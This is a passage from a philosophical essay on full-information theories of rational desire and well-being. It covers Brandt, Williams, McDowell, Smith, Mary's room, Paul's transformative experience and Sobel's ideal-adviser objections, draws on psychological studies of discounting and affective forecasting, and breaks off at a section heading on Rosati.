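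Shope objects to any definition of rational desire that depends on what would happen to the desire under other conditions. One reason to agree is that such a definition can misclassify curiosity. Suppose a woman who was adopted as a baby wants, for its own sake, to find out who her birth mother was. If the available information includes the mother's name, her wish will end as soon as she has the name in mind. Brandt's procedure would therefore count the wish as irrational, which is absurd. Brandt could make an exception for desires that end because people get what they wanted. Shope would rather look at what influences a desire in the actual situation, but he finds so many problems with this approach too that he settles for saying that rational desires are those that manifest rationality.

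Even when a desire would certainly fade, a person may have good reason to act on it. Hubin imagines someone who wants tripe for dinner but would lose the desire after repeatedly and vividly considering where tripe comes from. Someone else might no longer want to spend their life with a person if they knew every thought that person had had. These desires would fade because people are squeamish or insecure, and it is hard to see why that should count against eating the tripe or sharing a life with the person. Hubin contrasts them with an investor's desire for shares in a company whose stock is about to crash. The investor should lose that desire on learning of the crash, because they want the shares only to make money.

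Brandt can say that eating the tripe is rational "to a first approximation", his phrase for what people would do with their present desires if their thinking were as good as possible. On his view it is not fully rational, because full rationality requires the desires themselves to pass the test. But this only restates the verdict that Hubin rejects. On Brandt's causal definition, the origin of tripe is relevant simply because it disgusts the diner. Allan Gibbard, Don Loeb and David Velleman have raised other objections to relying on how vivid information affects desires.

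### Reason, desire and the person reflecting

Norman Daniels put the general problem in the title of a 1983 article, *Can Cognitive Psychotherapy Reconcile Reason and Desire?* According to Sennett, Daniels thinks that two of Brandt's aims conflict. Brandt wants to justify ethics by facts and logic alone, but he also wants a moral code to appeal to desires people actually have, or would have if they were rational, so that it is not alien to them. Daniels also finds the procedure too weak, because it leaves some clearly mistaken desires in place while Brandt refuses to use experts, drugs, or rewards and punishments against them. As a compromise, Daniels suggests using stronger methods, but only on the clearly mistaken desires.

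Brandt has a good reply to the compromise. A drug strong enough to end a craving for whisky might also end a love of music, so someone would have to decide beforehand which desires to use it on, and the procedure was supposed to decide that. If Daniels can already tell which desires are mistaken, he has some other test, and he needs to say what it is.

Sennett makes the opposite objection, that Brandt's procedure already contains more than facts and logic. Many of the treatments Brandt drew on combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, which may make people more receptive, so their success is poor evidence that information would work alone. Brandt excludes relaxation but keeps repetition, vividness and timing, and Sennett doubts that these are any more cognitive. A person can rationally believe a train timetable without picturing it ten times. Desires may just respond to facts more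 slowly than beliefs do, but they also respond to drugs and conditioning, so Brandt has to explain why the influence of facts should settle whether a desire is rational. The explanation is easy for beliefs, because a belief is supposed to be true. Sennett sees no similar argument for intrinsic desires, and Brandt does not seem to have one.

Connie Rosati's objection concerns the agency of the person undergoing Brandt's procedure. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses her argument that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. People can have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Ruth, for example, might want to become someone who respects skilled manual work, whatever she feels about it now. In Brandt's procedure, she assembles the facts and waits to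 see what happens to her aversion, but she does not get to decide against it. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivations. If so, Ruth's ideal goes through the procedure as one more desire, and it may survive alongside the aversion. But Ruth uses the ideal to judge her aversion, and knowing that both would survive does not tell her which one to live by.

### The psychology since Brandt

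Brandt thought the psychological generalizations he relied on were sound, but allowed that they might need correction. He said that even then he would have shown how to use psychological theory to establish normative principles, and others could do the same with later theories. Daniels already suspected that classical learning theory was only a fragment of the truth.

Later evidence supports one of Brandt's important claims, that repeated thinking can change a learned response. In the experiment with the Christmas bauble and the banana box, people lost a learned fear this way whether or not they had mental images. Therapists use a similar method, imaginal exposure, for post-traumatic stress. Patients go through the memory aloud, repeatedly and in detail, and many improve. But they also have a therapist's encouragement, which Brandt would exclude, and the treatment is aimed at fear, so its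 success doesn't show that the same method would cure someone of wanting to be rich.

Researchers have also changed their minds about extinction, the fading of a learned response. The usual explanation is that the old association stays in place and the animal learns something new alongside it, roughly that the signal is harmless here and for now. Brandt's theory makes it natural to think of extinction as unlearning, but faded responses can return. Ivan Pavlov had already found that dogs which had stopped salivating at a signal would start again after a rest. Mark Bouton and other psychologists later studied rats that learned to fear a signal in one chamber and lost the fear in another. The rats were afraid again when they were back in the first chamber. A lost fear can also return after a single unexpected shock.

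If people's aversions work like this, Ruth may lose hers at her kitchen table and get it back in her father's hallway. It is then unclear whether the aversion has survived. If Brandt counts it as gone only when it would stay away everywhere, very few aversions will be irrational. If he counts it as gone once it fades during reflection, whether it is irrational may depend on where Ruth reflects. He could ask whether it would return where she has to decide, such as in a careers office or a training college, but he would need to explain why those places matter more than the hallway.

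Likes and dislikes may be more persistent than fears. Psychologists can make people like or dislike a neutral picture by showing it next to pleasant or unpleasant ones, and the new attitude often persists after the pairings stop, even when people no longer expect to see the pictures together. Ruth's feeling about electrical work is probably closer to this kind of dislike than to a fear of shocks. Going over the facts might then do little to change it, and the harder it is to change, the more likely it is to count as rational on Brandt's test.

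## Imagination as a source of new desires

In Brandt's procedure, Ruth pictures herself lifting the floorboards and then waits to see what happens to her aversion. The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave people a more active role. In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), he argued that a person's reasons for action depend on what they could come to want by deliberating soundly from their existing motivations. Imagining an outcome is part of deliberating, and it can end an old desire or start a new one.

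### Williams on sound deliberation

Williams calls everything that can move a person to act their "subjective motivational set". It contains desires, but also loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction. The account then comes to this:

*A has a reason to do X only if sound deliberation could lead from A's existing motivations to A's being motivated to do X.*

The word "sound" is meant first to exclude false beliefs. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin when it contains petrol. Williams denies that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though his desire and belief would explain his doing so, and he would be acting rationally given that belief. For Williams, a person's reasons should also be what they could correctly conclude by deliberating. So a desire gives no reason if it depends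 on a false belief, or if the person is wrong about what would satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on a false belief. His desire for gin doesn't, but it gives him no reason to drink the petrol because petrol won't satisfy it.

Hume could have agreed with nearly all of this, but Williams counts much more as deliberation than finding means to ends. For him it also includes working out how to fit two things you want into one week, or deciding what would make an evening entertaining. Someone may also favour a change only because they have not imagined what it would be like. Once they get "some more concrete sense of what would be involved", they may stop wanting it. Williams adds that imagination can also create desires, and that this matters in politics, but he gives no example.

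Suppose Joan knows that a choir meets in the church hall on Thursday evenings, what it sings and that it welcomes beginners, but she has never wanted to go. One night she imagines standing among the altos as the other parts come in around her, and now she wants to join. Her beliefs about the choir haven't changed. On Williams's account, she already had a reason to go before she imagined the scene, because she could have imagined it at any time.

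### Imagining well and being talked round

An advertisement might also have made Joan want to join. If every desire that an image causes came from sound deliberation, people would have reasons to buy most of what they see advertised.

Williams discusses a similar problem in the case of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family wants him to become a soldier because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Moving rhetoric might make him want to enlist and even believe he has a reason to. Williams says this would not satisfy someone who thinks Owen had that reason all along, because on their view he should come to want to enlist by "considering the matter aright". Williams demands that opponents distinguish considering a matter aright from being moved by rhetoric, but needs the same distinction to explain why Joan's evening at the sink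 counts as deliberation.

Williams allows that other people may encourage someone to imagine an outcome, so he cannot simply exclude persuasion. Accuracy is a better criterion. Vogt (2026) argues in *Deliberative Imagination* that imagining for the sake of a decision is governed by the same concern with evidence as belief. If Joan learns that the altos mostly sing one note, she should change the scene she imagines, and she is daydreaming if she keeps the old one because she likes it.

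Her desire must also respond to what she imagines. If she had just drunk two glasses of wine and would have been equally taken with the idea of canoeing, the scene she imagines could be accurate and still have little to do with why she wants to join. But accuracy and responsiveness together are still not enough. A recruiting sergeant could describe the comradeship of army life truthfully, leave out the mud, and produce a desire that responds to an accurate picture. The listener also needs to imagine the mud, in proportion to its importance. It is hard to say what that proportion is without bringing back the idea of due weight, which full-information theorists could not use.

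*The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* points out that Williams finds people's reasons indeterminate partly because imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. Williams welcomes this indeterminacy and sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He is probably right about how people think, but without such boundaries, in many cases nobody can say whether a person reached a new desire soundly.

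Michael Smith has tried to specify what imagination contributes. Smith (2012), in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, notes that Williams gives separate roles to knowing the facts and to imagining the outcome fully and accurately. Rationalists, whom Williams is supposed to oppose, can do the same. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, interprets the second role as a requirement of coherence. On this account, desiring something for its own sake consists partly in being disposed to feel pleased when imagining it and partly in being disposed to act in ways one believes will bring it about. If the thought of singing pleases Joan because of what singing is like, but she has no inclination to walk to the church hall, there is a mismatch between her feelings and her motivation, which her new desire removes.

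If Smith is right, imagining corrected Joan's desires, whereas the wine would only have changed them. But she could also restore coherence by ceasing to enjoy the thought, and the requirement of coherence does not determine which she should change. People also enjoy imagining things they would hate to happen, such as telling a whole dinner party what they think of it. Smith can exclude some of these cases because he requires the pleasure to come from the nature of the thing imagined, not from the fun of imagining it. The person may find it hard to tell the two apart. David Lewis relied on imagination even more heavily. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, he made full imaginative acquaintance with a thing a condition in his definition of value.

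### McDowell on conversion

According to Williams, anyone who says Owen has a reason to enlist regardless of his motivations must mean that Owen would come to want to enlist if he deliberated correctly. But deliberation has to start from some motivation, and Owen has none that would lead him to enlisting. So Williams concludes that such claims are false, or confused, or a misleading way of saying that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

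John McDowell replies in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995) that a person can come to see things correctly without reasoning their way there. Children who are brought up well come to care about the right things without arguing themselves into it. An adult whose upbringing went badly may have no motivation that an argument could work on. Only something like a religious conversion, which need not be a process of reasoning, might change him. Afterwards he may recognise a reason that he had all along. His new view is correct because it is how a person of good character would see the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that there are many related ways to connect reasons with motivation, which differ in which motivation they use and how they connect it to reasons.

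Suppose Joan's neighbour has never cared for company, and the choir doesn't appeal to him however much detail he imagines it in. Then he nearly dies of pneumonia, and comes home delighted by other people. McDowell can say that the neighbour was missing something before he fell ill. Williams has to say that singing with others became worth his while only after the illness, unless some motivation he had beforehand could have led him to it.

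Williams could reply by counting more kinds of thinking as deliberation. If there is no fixed boundary between reasoning and conversion, some conversions are extreme uses of imagination, and the reasons they reveal still depend on the person's motivations. But the more conversions Williams accepts, the less his theory rules out. If enough imagining could bring Owen to love regimental life, then by Williams's own account his family may be right that he has a reason to join the army.

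In a later reply to McDowell, Williams makes a better point, that a good person's reasons may not suit anyone else. A man who can never stop at one drink has a reason to stay out of the pub that a temperate man lacks. McDowell could answer that the good person, like Railton's ideal adviser, should advise the drinker rather than serve as his model. But if no deliberation could make the drinker care about the advice, Williams would ask in what sense it gives *him* a reason. McDowell thinks the advice only has to be correct, and the two disagree about this more than about imagination.

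Williams also says that people who insist on such reasons are accusing others of irrationality, and that the accusation is "bluff". This objection does not work against McDowell, who can say that the neighbour was missing something without having reasoned badly, like someone who doesn't get a joke.

Lillehammer's *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* raises a difficulty within Williams's theory. If "sound" deliberation has to meet standards that apply to people whatever they want, then their reasons depend on something besides their motivations. Williams answers that anyone who deliberates already wants to get the facts and the reasoning right. This is plausible for the man with the petrol but less so for imagination, since a patient who wants to know all the risks of an operation may strongly want not to picture it. If sound deliberation requires her to picture it anyway, that requirement does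 not come from her own motivations.

### Smith on putting desires in order

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), and in a paper the following year, Smith agreed that imagination can change desires but thought another kind of deliberation could change them far more. On his view, as Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes what Smith calls systematic justification, in which people ask whether some more general desire would justify the particular things they want for their own sake. If adding that desire would make their whole set of desires more coherent and unified, the new set is rationally preferable. People also have some reason to give up desires that don't fit the set. Lee Overton's 1996 review of the 1995 paper quotes Smith as saying that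 this process "creates new underived desires and destroys old".

Joan likes singing on coach trips, used to play in the depot's football team, and enjoys cooking for weddings with her sisters. She might notice that a general desire to do things with other people would unify these interests, and conclude that she would want to try the choir if her desires were in better order. Smith thinks she is incoherent if she believes this but has no wish to try it. She could get this far without imagining the choir, so someone with aphantasia could reason this way just as easily.

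Hills objects that rationality does not require anyone to generalise. Someone may like greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. They may decide that they love dogs, but they make no mistake if they reserve judgement on Scottish terriers. Williams could similarly argue that if Joan cares about having a unified set of desires, she can deliberate from that motivation, but if she doesn't, Smith has to show what she is getting wrong. Smith compares desires with beliefs, which are also better for being coherent and unified. But Sennett's doubt about Brandt applies here too, since desires, unlike beliefs, are not supposed to be true.

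Smith also had to claim that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances, since otherwise different people would still have different reasons. Overton sees no obvious reason why revising desires must change every arbitrary one, and doubts that people aspire to want just what everybody else wants.

Smith has since given up the book's argument for convergence. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* includes two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. One ends up with a utilitarian's desires and the other with a contractualist's. Smith could not say which of them started from credible premises without already knowing what is desirable, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Smith now hopes to derive convergence from the nature of agency. Without some such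 argument, two people could deliberate equally well, whether by using imagination or by systematizing their desires, and still end up wanting different things.

### Whether imagining reveals a desire or makes one

A follower of Hume might say that Joan wanted to sing with other people all along, and that the scene at the sink only made her notice it. There could be evidence for this, if perhaps she has always hummed the lower part to hymns on the radio or felt a little jealous when a friend joined a band. Without such evidence, the Humean can still say that she was disposed to want the choir as soon as she imagined it. This is true, but being disposed to form a desire is different from already having it, just as a man who would be drunk after six pints may be sober now.

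Williams can take a position between these. Because a person's motivations include patterns of emotional reaction, Joan's desire can be new and still grow out of something already there, such as a tendency to be moved by voices in harmony. This seems the most plausible description of her case, but it creates a problem for full-information tests. If imagining only reveals desires, the order in which Joan pictures the scenes should affect only how soon she finds out what she wants. If imagining produces desires, the order may also affect what she wants. If she had first pictured the cold hall and the stacking of chairs, she might have come to dislike the choir, and this might have affected how she imagined the singing. There would then be no single answer to what Joan would want if she were fully informed and had imagined everything.

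Vogt describes three ways in which an imagined scene can come to seem good or bad, and thinks each fits some decisions. Sometimes the scene provokes a feeling, as when a person imagines being married to someone and recoils. Such a person seems to have discovered an attitude they already had. Sometimes the scene provokes no feeling. A student who must take a philosophy course, and has no idea whether they would enjoy ethics or epistemology more, has to learn enough about both classes to imagine them and judge. And sometimes people imagine their own reaction as part of the scene, as when they try to predict whether they would be bored if they won the lottery, and these predictions can be wrong.

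### Imagined futures and delayed rewards

Psychologists have studied what imagining does to one particular preference, the preference for a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. They often describe a person's choices with the formula

*V = A / (1 + kD)*

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after D days, and k measures impatience. For someone with a k of 0.01, €40 in a hundred days is worth €20 today. If k fell by half, the same €40 would be worth about €27, and the person would turn down the €20.

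Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic Future Thinking Reduces Reward Delay Discounting*, offered people €20 immediately or a larger sum later. People were more willing to wait on trials where the screen also showed a few words about something they had planned for around the later date, such as a holiday in Paris. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022) combined 174 results from 48 articles on imagined futures and choices of this kind, including choices that affect health. On average, imagining the future made people more patient by 0.44 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55), so a typical person who had imagined a future event chose more patiently than about two thirds of those who had not. The effect was larger when the events were more vivid, more positive and related to the choice, and it remained after the researchers corrected for publication bias.

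Sidgwick's champagne drinker foresaw the hangover without feeling it in advance, and these experiments seem to show that imagination can supply that feeling. But people learn nothing about what €40 is worth by imagining a holiday in Paris, unless they mean to spend the money there, and they already knew they were going. Liu and colleagues (2013) also had people imagine unpleasant future events, and found that this made them less patient. If imagining only corrected a neglect of the future, a dreaded exam should make the later date as real as a holiday would. Some of the pleasure of the holiday seems to attach to the date, and so to the money. The larger effect for related events suggests that people also respond to what they imagine, so both kinds of influence are probably present.

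It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from imagining. In 2015, Kwan and colleagues found that reminders of personal future events increased patience even in people with amnesia who could hardly imagine such events. That same year, Palombo and colleagues found no such benefit in amnesic patients. Both groups of patients were small. If Kwan and colleagues are right, a reminder can increase patience just by drawing attention to a future event, and vividness adds to that effect.

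### Errors in predicting one's own feelings

If Joan's desire depends on how she expects singing to feel, it is only as sound as that expectation. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors in *Immune Neglect* how happy they would be in the first few years after getting or being denied tenure. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't. Former assistant professors who had been through the decision reported about 5.2 and 4.7. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences between them. But experiments that followed the same people over time have also often found that they overestimate how strongly an event will affect them.

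People also project their present state onto their future one. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. Some would receive it in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and others just after lunch. Among the late-afternoon group, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, but only 56% did if they had just eaten. They all knew when the snack would arrive, but their appetite when choosing seems to have affected what they imagined wanting.

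Levine and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, challenged the work on emotional events. They argued that researchers had often asked people how they would feel if something happened, and later how they were feeling in general. People took the first question to be about their feelings when thinking of the event, so their predictions were bound to look exaggerated. When they asked people about an election result and an exam grade, with both questions referring to the event, people accurately predicted how intense their feelings would be. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in 2013 that many studies had avoided this ambiguity and still found overestimates.

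The distinction is useful even if they are right. Joan may predict accurately how she'll feel while singing but misjudge how much happier the choir will make her life. Her desire to sing for its own sake depends only on the first prediction, but her decision to give up her Thursdays for it may depend on the second. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) found a similar pattern when they surveyed students in California and the Midwest. Both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied with life, but the two groups were equally satisfied. The students were probably right that California has nicer weather, but gave it too much weight.

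Vogt accepts that imagination is unreliable about such things but thinks it can support a good decision if it is good enough for the purpose at hand. Someone who steps outside on a wet night and imagines frogs on the patio will tread carefully, which is sensible even if there are no frogs. People can usually imagine how a friend took a remark well enough to know whether to apologise, and Vogt thinks it can be a "lame excuse" to say that nobody really knows what others feel. Even an accurately imagined feeling may not settle what to do. Someone with toothache may rightly expect to hate going to the dentist but should still go.

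Choices between jobs in different cities are harder, because much of what will happen is unpredictable and the person will have changed by then. Vogt suggests imagining such choices from several points of view, including other people's and one's own at the end of life, and revising the picture as one goes along.

"Well enough for the purpose" is a sensible standard, and much less demanding than Railton's unlimited imagination, but Vogt does not give people a way to tell when they have met it. A person can check whether they correctly imagined climbing to the seventh floor by taking the stairs, but if they move to California, they never learn how they would have felt in Ohio.

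Asking someone who has had an experience may work better than imagining it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted more accurately, although most participants expected the profile to be the better guide. The experiment had only 25 participants, but a second one, in which 88 people predicted their reactions to being judged by a peer, gave the same result. Joan might therefore learn more about whether she would enjoy the choir by asking one of the altos, especially if people cannot properly imagine singing in harmony until they have done it.

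## Whether full information requires having lived the alternatives

Joan can find out what it is like to sing in harmony by going to the church hall on a Thursday. In the 1980s, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has no such option because she has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television lectures. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato, but she has never seen a colour. Most people think that when she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.

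Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, it seems that some facts are not physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* calls this one of the most discussed arguments against physicalism. A full-information theorist can stay out of that dispute but needs to know what Mary lacks before she leaves the room. Suppose her captors offer to paint one wall red or green, and she will have to live with it for years. It isn't obvious whether she is fully informed about the choice.

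### What Mary gains

If Mary learns a new fact when she sees the tomato, she was not fully informed about the wall, because she could not have learned from her books how the wall would look to her. A full-information test would then require phenomenal knowledge even without a separate vividness requirement, since a person who lacked that knowledge would be missing some of the facts.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities rather than information. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Nemirow had originally proposed only the ability to imagine it. On this view, Mary is like someone who has read everything about bicycles but can't ride one. Lewis also compared her to a machine that recognises patterns by matching them against templates. The machine can make templates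 only from patterns it has met, so it may store a complete description of a new pattern and still lack the ability to recognise it.

If they are right, Mary has all the information about both walls but can't imagine either of them. Requiring a vivid representation would then be a further requirement beyond knowing the facts. This fits Lewis's definition of value, which requires full imaginative acquaintance with a thing and under which knowing the facts is not a substitute.

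Schwarz points out in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis uses "information" in a narrow sense, for whatever rules out some way the world might be. When Mary sees the tomato, she may well come to know that red looks like *this* and still be unable to rule out anything she couldn't rule out before. Most people who write about Lewis's claim read too much into it, taking him to mean that knowing what red looks like involves no knowledge of any fact.

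People with aphantasia are a problem for Nemirow's version of the ability hypothesis, which equates knowing what an experience is like with being able to imagine it. Many of them can't picture red at all, but they would still say they know what it looks like. Lewis can answer that they recognise red when they see it. That is a fair reply about knowledge, but recognising colours on sight is less useful for choosing between two colours before a wall is painted.

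The full-information theorist may not have to decide between facts and abilities. Howell (2007) argues that all the plausible replies to Jackson, however different they look, involve conceding that being in a state gives people some understanding they can't gain in any other way. Howell concludes from this that nobody could understand the world completely from an objective point of view, though it doesn't follow that the mind is non-physical.

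Lewis would have disagreed about "any other way". He thought experience was the best teacher, but accepted that very precise brain surgery, or magic, might give the same abilities to someone who had never seen red. This matters because the idealized person, A+, is imaginary, so theorists can give A+ any brain they like. A+ needs whatever experience leaves behind, and living through the outcome is only the usual way to get it. Still, an A+ who can remember, as if from the inside, what it is like to live with a red wall for years is hardly different from one who has done it. Mary has no such memory, and neither does an AI system that has only read about pain.

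### Choices that nobody can preview

L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, has argued that ordinary people are often in Mary's position. She opens her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, about a chance to become one. People would want to make such a momentous choice as rationally as they could. But nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire before becoming one, so it is unclear how anyone could make an informed decision. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can find out what it is like only by having it.

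Paul's argument combines two principles, which Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, finds plausible at first sight. The first is that people can't know what a new kind of experience is like until they have had it. Most people think this is true of Mary and seeing red. The second is that people can't judge the subjective value of an experience unless they know what it is like. This is a natural thought, because by subjective value Paul means the value of what it is like to have the experience.

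Decision theory shows where the difficulty comes in. It tells people to choose the act with the highest expected value:

*expected value of an act = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability × value*

Suppose Clare is deciding whether to have a child. She values her life without one at 3. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she would take to motherhood and a 30% chance that she wouldn't, an outcome worth −5. If taking to it would be worth 10, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, so she should have one. If it would be worth only 4, the expected value is 1.3, so she shouldn't. Paul argues that Clare has no rational way to choose between 10 and 4, because the right number depends on what it is like to love a child of her own, which she can't know before she has one.

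The main reply is that Clare can estimate the number without knowing what motherhood is like. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine Mary at a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", where customers have an experience that almost none of them has had before. It is free, and thousands have tried it, all of whom say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she obviously has good reason to go in. Likewise, people who have never suffered extreme torture can be sure they would hate it, and would be right to refuse an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

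Dougherty and colleagues distinguish what an experience is like from how valuable it is to someone. Mary may prefer the taste of sugar to salt while her guard prefers salt, even if each tastes the same to her as to the guard. People can learn how valuable an experience would be to them from what others say and do, and from partly similar experiences of their own. This evidence may be mixed. If half the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think her chances of liking it are about even, and whether she should try it depends on her attitude to risk.

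They also point out that Paul's argument would apply to far more than becoming a vampire or having a child. If Mary accepts a date, there is some small chance that it will lead to parenthood, so she would need to assign a value to parenthood before she could rationally say yes. Almost any choice has some chance of leading to something new, so the argument would rule out rational decisions about even ordinary matters, and it probably has a false premise.

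Cath suggests that the argument may depend on an ambiguity between complete and rougher knowledge of what something is like. Only experience gives people complete knowledge, but rougher knowledge may be enough to put a value on the thing. Clare has looked after her sister's baby and has been in love, so she already has some relevant knowledge.

Parents' reports are harder to rely on than those of the customers at the funfair, because becoming a parent may have changed what they care about. A friend of Clare's who loved solitude at thirty may say at thirty-five that she never misses it, and Clare could reasonably wonder whether this is good news. Dougherty and colleagues think that major decisions are hard because of separate problems already known to decision theorists, and this seems to be one of them. Clare would have the same worry even if she knew exactly what motherhood was like.

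Their reply is good enough for someone who has to decide, but it is less help to a full-information theorist who thinks that informed desires make things good. The customers' enthusiasm is evidence that Mary would value the closet if she knew what was in it. For such a theorist, that informed preference makes the closet good for Mary, so there has to be a fact about whether she would have it. This is easy to accept for one closet, but much harder if Mary has to compare every life she might lead.

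### Judging pain while feeling it

Other people's reports are better at showing that something is bad than at conveying how bad it is. Knowing that the pain would be extreme is enough for anyone to refuse two dollars to be tortured. But most legal definitions of torture depend on how severe the pain is, so officials deciding which interrogation methods count as torture need to know more exactly how much pain each one causes.

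*What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments in which people feeling even a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes were more likely to call that method torture, or unethical, than people not in pain. Someone who is shivering, for example, would be more likely to condemn leaving a prisoner in a freezing cell. People in pain might have been exaggerating its severity, people not in pain might have been underestimating it, or both. The fourth experiment indicated that people not in pain underestimated it.

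Nearly every adult has been cold, sore or exhausted. The comfortable participants therefore probably knew something of what the pain felt like, and would have recognised it at once if it had started. If they still underestimated it, having had an experience is not enough to judge it properly. Sidgwick's drinker, for example, orders champagne even though he has had hangovers before. In Lewis's terms, the participants may have kept the ability to recognise the pain while their ability to imagine it had weakened.

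But participants felt only minutes of mild pain and had to extrapolate to the much worse things a prisoner goes through. They were also deciding what to call a method and whether it was ethical, whereas a full-information test asks what people would want. And being in pain doesn't always improve a choice. A patient halfway through a tooth extraction, for example, may choose badly because of the pain. Even so, if people judge the severity of a pain best while they are feeling it, no one can be in the best position to judge every experience at once. Someone comparing a winter outdoors with a winter by the fire can't be shivering and warm at the same time.

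### One adviser with every experience

Much the same problem arises for whole lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that defining a person's good by their fully informed preferences is unworkable, though he later defended idealization because it gives people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. The adviser has to know about every life the person could lead. She could learn about these lives by reading about them or by living them, but Sobel thinks neither method is adequate.

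Mary's case shows the disadvantage of only reading about an experience. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, the crucial claim is that some experiences are revelations, containing information that people can't get in any other way. If so, an adviser who had only read about a life might misjudge it, however long and accurate the account. Gwern also describes a reply by Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense" and thinks an adviser could assess a life perfectly well without taking up its point of view. Tupa's reply is convincing for a life in a torture chamber but much less so for Mary's wall, where the options differ in little besides how red and green look.

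If the adviser has to live the lives, she could live them one after another and remember them all. Sobel objects that she then couldn't learn what life is like for an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers, because she would know those options from the lives she remembers. She also couldn't learn what a first kiss is like, because she would remember earlier kisses. The order in which she lives the lives would also affect her, as the order of imagined scenes might have affected Joan.

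Sobel therefore considers a better proposal. The adviser lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next and so on, then gets all her memories back at the end. Because she forgets, her earlier lives don't affect how she experiences later ones, and she can have a first kiss in each. But suppose Tom might become either a monk in a silent order or a bookmaker, and his adviser has lived both lives. As a monk she was at peace and thought very little about money, while as a bookmaker she loved the noise and thought monks were wasting their time. When both sets of memories return, she has to judge the monk's life from a point of view the monk never had, and remembering that peace alongside forty years at the racecourse may be quite unlike living in it.

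*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that crazy88 co-wrote for LessWrong, sets out three further objections from Sobel's paper. The adviser might go mad when she remembers so many lives. A theorist could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Tom to speak for him would go mad, leaving no suitable adviser. She might also decide that Tom would be better off dead, because after such perfection she sees his life as people might see their own after severe brain damage. Finally, Tom at twenty and Tom at fifty would have different advisers, who might disagree. Listening to only one would be arbitrary, and combining their advice would require a rule for trading off their preferences.

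The worry about death has the simplest answer. In a comment on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that it comes from a known bias in human judgement. People evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and typically weigh losses two to two and a half times as heavily as equal gains. The adviser sees Tom's life as a loss compared with hers. Since this bias already makes people's preferences inconsistent, any sensible idealization would remove it. Another commenter thinks an adviser who found ordinary life so poor would recommend raising Tom to her level, though that doesn't help Tom if nobody can do it.

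Yudkowsky also questions whether living a life makes anyone the best judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. Sidgwick had a similar worry about the contented pig. But the adviser needs grounds for discounting the addict's enthusiasm, since the addict is the one who knows what heroin is like.

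Gwern's own objection is that Sobel requires the adviser never to be wrong. People compare lives all the time, and do it well enough when the choice is between a day with a good book and a day being beaten by baboons. If the adviser may make mistakes, she can work from incomplete information, and it matters less that she can't make some comparisons. This is a reasonable standard for anyone who uses an imagined adviser to *find out* what is good for Tom. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses advisers this way, to develop a method by which an AI could learn what people value. It proposes simulating many versions of a person, with different histories, that would vote and bargain with one another. No version would have lived every life, and the paper admits that if most of the lives drove people mad, a careless selection could lead to "a vote by the mad".

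Full-information theorists who think the adviser's wishes *make* things good for Tom can't excuse her small errors, because on their view she can't be wrong about what is good for him. They would do better to accept a suggestion from one of Gwern's readers, who thinks Sobel expects too much precision. A good definition of baldness leaves some cases undecided. Similarly, if some equally well-informed advisers would choose the monastery for Tom and others the racecourse, perhaps neither life is better for him. This reply works well if such cases are rare, but Sobel's argument suggests that they would include many of the choices on which people most want advice.

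### Rosati on the stranger who advises

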